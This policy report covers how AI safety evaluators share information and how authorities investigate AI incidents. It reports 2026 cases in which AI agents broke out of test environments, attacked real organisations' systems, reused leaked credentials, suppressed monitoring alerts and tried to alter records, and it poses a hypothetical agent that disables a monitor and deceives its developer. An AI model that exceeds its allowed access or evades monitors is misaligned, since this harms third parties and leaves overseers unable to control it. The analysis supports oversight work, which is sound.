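Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising work on scheming around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo follows this design. A claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" makes clear what evidence an evaluator needs and when the company has withheld it. Evaluators might check only what the developer chose to claim, so they should be able to add claims of their own, including one about whether the company keeps its commitments.

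Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access and more work.

The levels could help planners tell useful overlap from duplication. A second audit at a higher level can test assumptions that the first auditors had to accept, such as whether the company supplied complete records. Repeating an audit at the same level with the same documents is less likely to reveal anything new. But a level measures only the depth of an audit, so a company could have a very thorough audit of its alignment tests and none of its protection against theft.

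### Ten weeks and five claims

Suppose a group of evaluators has ten weeks of staff time to check five safety claims. Four are the claims Apollo is examining, and the fifth is that OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking one claim once takes two weeks, so the group can do five checks. It can check every claim once, or it can check the two most serious claims twice and one other claim once, leaving two unchecked.

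All the figures here are invented. Each claim has a 10% chance of having a serious fault behind it. A fault behind either of the two most serious claims would do 10 units of harm, and one behind any other claim would do 1 unit. With no checks, the expected harm is 2.3 units (0.1 × 23). A check misses 30% of faults, as in the earlier examples, and OpenAI fixes every fault a check finds.

Checking each claim once leaves 0.69 units of expected harm (2.3 × 0.3). If evaluators check each claim twice, the expected harm depends on how often both checks miss the same fault.

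| Assumption | Each claim checked once | Two gravest claims checked twice |
|---|---|---|
| The two checks' misses are unrelated | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Both checks find the same faults hard | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| The second check is a copy of the first | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Both find the same faults hard, and the three lesser claims are three times as likely to hide one | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Checking the gravest claims twice is better if the second check catches at least 23% of the faults that the first missed and those claims are much more serious than the rest. If the same faults are hard for both checks to catch, the two gravest claims must involve about four times as much harm as the others for repetition to be better. Both plans use five checks, so they should produce about the same number of false alarms.

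The last row is a reason to be careful with claims that nobody has examined. A planner may call a claim minor only because no one has looked for faults in it, and this could easily be true of OpenAI's record of keeping its commitments. In that case, it is better to start by checking every claim once, and planners can use the results to decide where to spend the next ten weeks.

The evaluators could also replace the second full checks with reviews. Suppose a one-week review of a check catches 40% of the faults the check missed. The evaluators could then check and review the two gravest claims in six weeks and use the other four weeks to check two more, leaving one claim unchecked. Under the assumptions of the last row, this plan leaves 0.84 units of expected harm, slightly less than under either of the other plans. Its advantage over checking each claim once disappears if reviews catch less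 than about 35% of the faults the checks missed.

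## What do evaluators need to tell one another, and what prevents it?

Evaluators need to know what everyone else is testing to divide ten weeks of work sensibly. They also need to know one another's methods to compare results, and they need a prompt warning when a test goes wrong. But an evaluator who hears another's result too soon may search less thoroughly, and developers want to keep some of this information private.

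### What to share, and when

The right time to share something depends on what another evaluator would do with it.

| Information | What another evaluator can do with it | When to share it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plans | Choose a different test, or repeat one deliberately | Before testing | Everyone settles on the same methods |
| Methods and settings | Tell whether two results are comparable | In outline before testing, in full afterwards | Attackers learn how to bring out dangerous abilities |
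| Findings | Act on a danger, or look into a disagreement | After the other evaluator has recorded its own results | Early knowledge biases the second test |
| Incident facts | Fix the same fault before it does harm | Immediately | Details expose weaknesses that nobody has repaired |
| Test questions | Run exactly the same test | Rarely | Developers train on them, which ruins the test |

The international network of government institutes has published advice on reporting. Canada's industry department, ISED, contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. Readers need the uncertainty to compare results. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. If another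 evaluator reports 87%, the two results may not disagree, but readers who see only the scores could think somebody made a mistake.

ISED suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. With a new jailbreak, for instance, the developer needs the full method to fix the weakness. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive details under suitable controls, while the public gets a general description that wouldn't help an attacker.

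Published test questions tend to end up in training data, so later models may have learned the answers. ISED therefore wants evaluators to withhold some questions, and thinks that only withholding a large share would reduce the problem substantially. If a model then scores much higher on the published questions than on the withheld ones, this suggests that it has seen the published ones before.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how much harm a leak could do. It proposes that the two institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an incident by default, and decide case by case on detailed test methods and on results for released models. They would not normally give the whole network results from before a model's release or detailed reports of security incidents at AI companies.

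Thurnherr therefore puts incident reports in her most restricted group, although other evaluators may need them sooner than anything else. She allows for less detailed versions, and a short warning is often enough, such as "Check whether your test machines can reach the internet", which gives away no trade secrets. She also warns that if institutes avoid all duplication, they could create a research "monoculture" in which nobody scrutinises a shared method.

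### Testing before comparing

People's judgements tend to stay close to an answer they have already heard, which psychologists call anchoring. In AI evaluation, this could happen through ordinary debugging. Suppose one team reports that a model attacks off-limits systems in 5% of runs, and a second team knows this when it runs its own test. If the second team gets 30%, it will probably search its code for a mistake. If it gets 6%, it probably won't, even if a bug has hidden most of the attacks. Mistakes that bring its result closer to the first team's are therefore more likely to go uncorrected.

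This could cancel much of the benefit of a second check. In the earlier example, two independent checks that each miss 30% of faults together miss 9%. If the second team knows where the first found nothing and searches those areas half as effectively, it catches 35% of the remaining faults instead of 70%. The two checks together then miss 19.5% (0.3 × 0.65). These figures are invented, but the nurses Westbrook and colleagues studied had a similar problem when they knew a colleague's answer before checking a dose.

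Evaluators can avoid accidental repetition and still get independent answers if they share plans before testing and results only afterwards, because knowing another team's plan compromises independence less than knowing its result. They would first tell one another which claims and model versions they will test, roughly how, and what they will count as a failure. Each team would then test without seeing anyone else's results, including the developer's, and leave a dated copy of its findings with a neutral party. The teams would exchange results and full settings only after that, and rerun any tests whose results disagreed. Publishing the original findings alongside any corrections would let readers see which teams changed their conclusions.

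Evaluators often don't have time for the comparison. Apollo had three days on Astra and could hardly have spent two of them discussing differences. Reviewers cannot work blind in the same way, because their job is to examine someone else's evidence, but they can read the raw data before the conclusions.

A team that finds a test is dangerous should warn other teams at once, even while the teams are keeping their results from one another. Saying that a test environment leaks doesn't reveal how any model scored.

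### The breaches of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

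All six runs involved a test environment from Irregular, the commercial tester that later worked on Astra. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after it identified the target as real.

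OpenAI (2026) announced two further cases on August 4. In an Irregular test that was also meant to be offline, an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. In the UK AISI hacking test where agents had reached the live internet, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

| Breach | When it happened | Discovery | Warning to others | Public disclosure |
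|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | OpenAI traced it to its agents on July 20 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Claude in Irregular's environment | Earliest cases in April | July 24 | Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the victims on July 27 | July 30 |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment | Not stated | Not stated | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | August 4 |
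| Two developers' models in UK AISI's test | Test began on July 25 | July 28 | UK AISI told OpenAI on August 3 | By August 4 |

CTech mentions reports of similar behaviour by Meta's models, and OpenAI says Irregular told it of related incidents at other labs, which OpenAI does not name. Neither statement is detailed enough to show whether an earlier warning could have helped those companies.

### Could a warning have arrived in time?

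Nobody noticed the April breaches when they happened, so nobody could have warned others then. Anthropic found them about three months later and told the public six days after that. Faster sharing would have saved a few days at most, while reading the transcripts sooner could have saved months. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

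If someone had found the April breaches promptly, a warning could have reached UK AISI long before its July test and OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. The warning might not have prevented that attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection left open by mistake. At best, it might have persuaded OpenAI to watch its tests more closely.

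The UK AISI test is the only later case where the known dates allow time for a warning. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday, July 24, and the institute's test began the next day, so a phone call that Friday would have arrived in time.

It isn't clear that the call would have changed anything. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools, so it didn't need to hear about an accidental connection. It could have used the more specific lesson that models may attack real systems if nobody tells them exactly what is off limits. UK AISI later identified unclear instructions about internet use as a possible cause of its own incident, and Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its cases. But Anthropic would have had to reach that conclusion within a day. OpenAI's public disclosure four days earlier had also given UK AISI a good reason to check.

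The case of OpenAI's models at Irregular can't be settled because OpenAI has not said when the breach happened. The case still shows how a mistake by a shared contractor can affect several developers at once, though the contractor is also in the best position to warn them all.

Public disclosure seems to have worked better here than any private channel. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, and Anthropic found the breaches the following day. It told Irregular, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about the breach by OpenAI's own models. The dates suggest that Anthropic's message led Irregular to do so, though neither company says this. If it did, OpenAI's disclosure of one incident helped it learn of another within eight days.

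UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it but took six days to tell OpenAI. It may have needed that time to establish what had happened, but a brief early notice would have let OpenAI check whether Sol was doing the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI has promised to set clearer rules for outside testers on internet access, monitoring, when to stop, and how to report an incident, separately from any legally required report. Irregular is writing a paper on how to run hacking tests safely.

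### Why companies and evaluators hold back

Trade secrets are one barrier to sharing. AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to the Reuters article in The Straits Times. A single test score reveals little, but a large collection of a model's private reasoning could help a rival work out how the company trained it. MINT Lab reports that Apollo suggests having evaluators work on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much data can leave. Apollo also points out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle secrets of comparable value.

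Security is a better reason for caution, because a leak could harm people outside the company. To find out whether a model can help with a biological attack, evaluators develop ways of getting it to try, and anyone who stole those methods could use them too. Thurnherr notes that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. That is a strong argument against circulating the methods widely, though it gives evaluators little reason to hide that the test exists.

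Confidentiality contracts can restrict how evaluators share even their own conclusions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public post. The right to approve a whole post gives a company more power than the right to remove secrets, because the company could also object to the wording or emphasis. Such a contract may also prevent an evaluator from warning one developer about a weakness it found at another.

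Evaluators without legal powers also have to consider their future access. Thurnherr warns that if an institute shares a company's information too widely, the company may stop providing it, and the institute might not even know what to ask for.

Competition law also complicates communication between rival developers. American and European law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit production, and authorities can treat an exchange of commercial plans as part of such an agreement. A schedule of safety tests could reveal when a company intends to release its next model. A warning about a faulty test environment is much less sensitive. Developers could reduce the legal risk by sending their plans to a government institute, which would tell the others only what they need to know, for example that someone is already testing for a particular danger.

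The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. But Irregular and UK AISI, which both had information that developers needed in July, are not members. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of the breaches mentions the agreement, so it is unclear whether the companies used it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

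Individual employees can also get into trouble over what they share. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started a leak investigation. It suspected the three researchers of giving secrets about its models' design to an outside safety researcher, and its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The investigators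 found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with the outside researcher on Signal, a private messaging app.

OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's October 9 statement, which denies that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI told reporters that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. It had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

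The researchers call these reasons a pretext. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR had been part of his job. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to his account in the Hindustan Times, he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him.

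Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for her work, and says she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI responded that it had no problem with the access itself. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

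Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal or privacy reasons. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it kept METR as one of the four evaluators it announced in November. Korbak's claim that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders is harder to check. It is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know which conversations broke the rules may stop talking to outsiders altogether.

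The researchers' letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken different approaches. Under an agreement Anthropic announced in October, its employees should share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, only authorised employees may discuss confidential matters, and Infobae reports that there must be a record of formal conversations. OpenAI's approach probably protects secrets better, but Anthropic's gives evaluators a better chance of hearing about problems that nobody expected when the agreement was drawn up.

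### Redactions and attestations

METR's redaction summary statement, which opens its Hugging Face report, gives a company a reason to be open about what it removes. METR and OpenAI first tried to agree on wording that described each removal. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important removal, METR would have used the statement to tell readers that something was missing.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has more detailed rules. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. UA.News reports a similar promise about access: OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it would look bad.

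Readers could still be left with a conclusion and no evidence. Another evaluator with access to the same records could examine the removed evidence and publish only whether it supports the conclusion. METR already has some access to OpenAI's training records, so it might be able to do this for part of Apollo's work if OpenAI agreed.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had ignored an alarm, for example, Apollo would have to find the alarm in the records or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

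This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But a company is least likely to confirm the most damaging statements, and the agreed access may not cover the records that would prove them. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore an important safeguard. It will work best if Apollo can say what the refused attestation was about, since readers can learn little from a count of refusals alone.

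### Testing a model without seeing it

Redaction doesn't help with secret test questions, because they need to be kept secret from the developer. An evaluator who uses a developer's ordinary interface sends the developer every question in readable form. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which developers almost never do.

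OpenMined, which makes privacy software, worked with AVERI and Google on a way around this problem. They published the results on August 27, 2026, and MINT Lab explains how the method works. AVERI's questions and Google's model were loaded into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Before anything secret went in, both sides had to approve the programs that would run there. The hardware then produced a signed record that let each side check that the enclave was running only the approved programs.

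The programs also contained secrets. Google didn't want to reveal how it runs its models, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades answers. The designers therefore split the code into small pieces and let each side hide the sensitive ones. The hidden pieces could use only functions from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator could accept code it couldn't read, because the code couldn't send the questions out.

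AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test that the industry group MLCommons maintains. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. This was a considerable advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and UK AISI, which used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows from a public dataset.

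The pilot fell short of its design. Rebuilding all of Google's code from approved functions was too much work, so some of it stayed hidden without the intended restrictions, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and checked the record of what was running, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system to verify it. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The pilot's model fitted on a single graphics chip, but frontier models need many, and the designers have not yet shown that the method works at that size.

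AVERI reported its findings to Google confidentially, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot protected the questions and the model, but the public learned only about the method. A future agreement could let the evaluator publish its score without revealing any questions.

Using the method more widely should take little extra computing, since Nvidia measured the increase at less than 5%. Most of the expense came from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, so a standard contract and a shared library of approved code would probably save more than faster chips would.

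## Which authority leads when several have a claim?

METR and Apollo can examine only what a developer agrees to show them. Public authorities have legal powers to demand evidence. During 2026 many of them questioned OpenAI about its agents' break-ins at other organisations, but no law put any one authority in charge.

### The official inquiries

| Inquiry | Power used | Main question | Position in December 2026 |
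|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Civil investigative demands, the FTC's form of subpoena | Have AI companies misled consumers or put them at risk? | Demands sent in October; no known findings |
| Senate subcommittee on disaster management | A letter | Why did OpenAI keep testing after it saw warning signs? | Answers were due on October 1; no known findings |
| California Attorney General | A subpoena, then a lawsuit | Did OpenAI mislead the public and endanger it? | Lawsuit filed on November 16; no known ruling |
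| Australian parliamentary committee | Public hearings | How should Australia regulate frontier AI? | Final report published; recommendations not binding |

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, were among the first to act. In early August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the attack on Hugging Face, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their joint letter also helped protect evidence for inquiries that had not yet begun. States in the group could still act alone. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* lists Alabama as a member, and *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a separate subpoena on August 24.

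The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency also plans to subpoena other organisations. If these include outside evaluators, their confidential notes could become evidence, and developers might then tell evaluators less.

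Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee used the weakest power of the four. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in a letter on September 9, but the company was not legally required to answer. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that it would fully comply. House members had earlier asked for internal incident logs by August 24, and OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late. One of those members, Greg Casar, complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for making the evidence public.

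California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, published an independent report, and would keep working with Bonta's office. It thinks the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

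California relies on a law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from that conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties. The total could be far higher if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The court orders could still matter more, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

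Australia's inquiry already existed when the government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a hearing on October 6. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, went instead and apologised. By the time the committee's final report made 46 recommendations, the government had announced its own plan for compulsory standards and a regulator to enforce them.

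### Who can obtain the technical evidence?

All four inquiries would benefit from much the same evidence: complete records of what the agents did, records of what staff knew, and access to the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes Hawley's complaint that the outside investigators could not query that model, but a senator's letter cannot give them that access.

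The FTC is in the best position to collect evidence that other American authorities could use. Under the FTC Act, it can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. It can share what it collects with state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, and it cannot cite confidentiality to refuse a congressional committee's request. So California and the Senate could both use the FTC's evidence without demanding everything again. But the FTC does not have to share with California, and its own questions concern consumers, so it might never ask for the training records that would explain why the agents behaved as they did.

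California may learn more from its lawsuit than from its subpoena. Each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. But judges often order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, so other authorities might not see what California obtained. A case can also take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved.

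The Australian committee had less power over a company whose executives and records are mostly in the United States, but it still got useful admissions. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to examine a model directly. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk to the whole EU market. This power may not cover a research model that OpenAI never offered in Europe.

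An authority that won access to all the records would still have to analyse them. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour, using AI models on about 7,000 specialised chips. No attorney general's office can match a search of that scale. Bonta had been planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" since at least November 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A few such people could choose which records to demand and check samples of OpenAI's work, but they could not repeat the search.

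### What developers have to report

An authority can also learn of an incident from a report that the developer is legally required to make. The table compares the main reporting duties in Europe and the United States with the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026.

| Law or agreement | Who checks the model | What the developer reports | To whom | How fast | Does compliance elsewhere count? |
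|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer, outside evaluators and, if it chooses, the Commission | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Following the Code helps to show compliance with the Act; a report to an American state does not count |
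| California's SB 53 | The developer, which must disclose how it uses outsiders | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes, if the state recognises an equivalent federal rule |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A report to California does not count |
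| White House Accord | The company and an outside auditor | Nothing that the law can enforce | No authority with power to compel a report | No binding deadline | Does not replace any legal duty |

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a set of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also lists an external auditor and a board committee among the commitments. Ignoring these commitments might embarrass a company but would not be illegal.

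Other state measures focus on who does the checking. Illinois's SB 315 will require compliance audits from 2028. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Another California bill, SB 813, originally proposed letting private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers who volunteered. A certified developer could then use the certificate in its defence if sued over harm caused by its AI. This would give the certifier's check a lot of weight in court, so victims could lose their cases because of a careless certifier's mistakes.

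California defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the term suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. New York's amended law takes much the same approach.

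The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a duty to report it under SB 53 would probably depend on how seriously one took the agents' attempts to alter their records. This helps explain how LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* can report that the United States has no system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Without such a system, California has little to recognise under the clause on equivalent federal rules.

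### One incident, six reports

Suppose that at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer discovers that an agent running on its released model switched off a monitor, broke into a German hospital supplier's computer systems and copied confidential files. Nobody was hurt. The developer concludes that the agent deceived it and that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

The developer must tell New York by Thursday, March 4. The EU's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first European report is due by Saturday, March 6. The California report is due by March 16. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If the developer resolves the incident ten weeks after its first European report, it must send the EU AI Office two updates and a final report.

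That makes six reports to three authorities, plus anything that Illinois, privacy law or the developer's contracts may require. The first three reports would contain nearly the same facts. Writing them separately is duplication in the strict sense unless one authority can notice or do something the others cannot. A common form with room for local questions would remove most of the extra work if the developer sent it by the earliest deadline.

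If the agent had not interfered with the monitor, California and New York would probably not require a report, even though the files and the victim would be the same. A developer that wanted to report as little as possible could therefore argue that its agent had been careless, not deceptive. Shorter deadlines would not solve this, because the argument is about whether the incident must be reported at all.

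### Nine days in Canberra

Authorities can also lose time after a report arrives. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal on June 19, Australian time. The company's security team had documented the incident by August 12, but it did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10.

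The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete.

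Those nine days added fairly little to the nearly 12 weeks that OpenAI had taken to report the break-in, but they would have mattered a good deal if the agent had still been inside the portal. A single, staffed contact point for AI incidents, required to alert the agencies concerned, would have shortened the wait in Canberra without requiring more reports from the developer. Australia is moving in this direction. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the planned national standards will specify how companies must notify the government.

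The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into the break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Aviation's rule for who goes first

After a plane crash, the police, the regulator, the airline, the manufacturer and the victims' lawyers may all want the wreckage. American law settles most of these competing claims in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, and its investigations take priority over those of any other federal agency.

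Even when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has priority, other agencies can investigate under their own powers, and the law requires them and the NTSB to exchange information promptly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, takes part in the NTSB's investigations but has no vote on the cause. This matters because a crash may reveal that the FAA approved a bad design.

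Suspected crime is an exception. If the US attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash, the FBI takes priority, though the NTSB can continue its own work. Congress added this rule in 2000, after the two agencies' long and sometimes tense parallel investigations of TWA Flight 800, which had exploded off New York in 1996. The FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or missile and found none. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, most likely because of a short circuit.

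The Hugging Face attack would have tested this exception. For the first few days, nobody at Hugging Face knew who was responsible, and a break-in with stolen credentials looks like a crime. Under aviation's rule, the FBI might well have led the investigation at first. Once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents and there was no sign that a person had ordered it, the reason for giving the FBI priority would no longer have applied. An AI law should specify how the lead passes from one agency to another, because investigators will often begin without knowing whether a person directed the attack.

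The NTSB doesn't employ an expert on every engine and control system, so it makes the manufacturer, the airline and others "parties" to the investigation. They supply specialists who help collect and examine the evidence under the NTSB's direction. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's own staff do the final analysis and its board members decide the probable cause.

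Manufacturers can still influence the result through the people they send. RAND, a research organisation, warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that parties to NTSB investigations had conflicts of interest when they faced expensive lawsuits, and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts. That advice applies even more strongly to AI, where the developer holds nearly all the evidence and a far larger share of the expertise than an aircraft maker does.

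METR and Redwood accepted terms at OpenAI that let the company redact their report. Party status would reverse those terms. The NTSB decides what to publish. It has to protect trade secrets, but it can disclose one to protect health and safety after hearing the owner's objections.

### Findings that nobody can use in court

The NTSB writes its final reports to prevent future accidents, and the law bars anyone from using them as evidence in a civil case for damages. Victims can still sue and use the factual records that investigators collected, but they must prove the cause with their own experts. This separation is supposed to make engineers more willing to speak frankly.

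No such separation protects AI companies, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws on information from the company itself. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and its published research on how hard capable models are to supervise. His figure of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. A competitor that kept no such count would have given him less evidence.

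Copying the NTSB's rule would not have prevented this. The rule applies to the Board's report in suits for damages, but Bonta is using the company's own statements and asking for penalties and court orders. A wider rule might go too far, because a company could disclose everything to the safety investigators to keep it away from prosecutors.

Australia's committee has proposed something in between. Regulators could not use information from compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. Companies would then have one less reason to keep their reports vague. The proposal would work only if regulators could show that their evidence came from outside the report.

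### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a smaller version of the NTSB for chemical plants, and its recent history is a warning to anyone who wants a similar board for AI. Congress created it in 1990 to find the causes of chemical accidents. It can demand evidence and recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write regulations. As with the NTSB, nobody can use its conclusions in a suit for damages.

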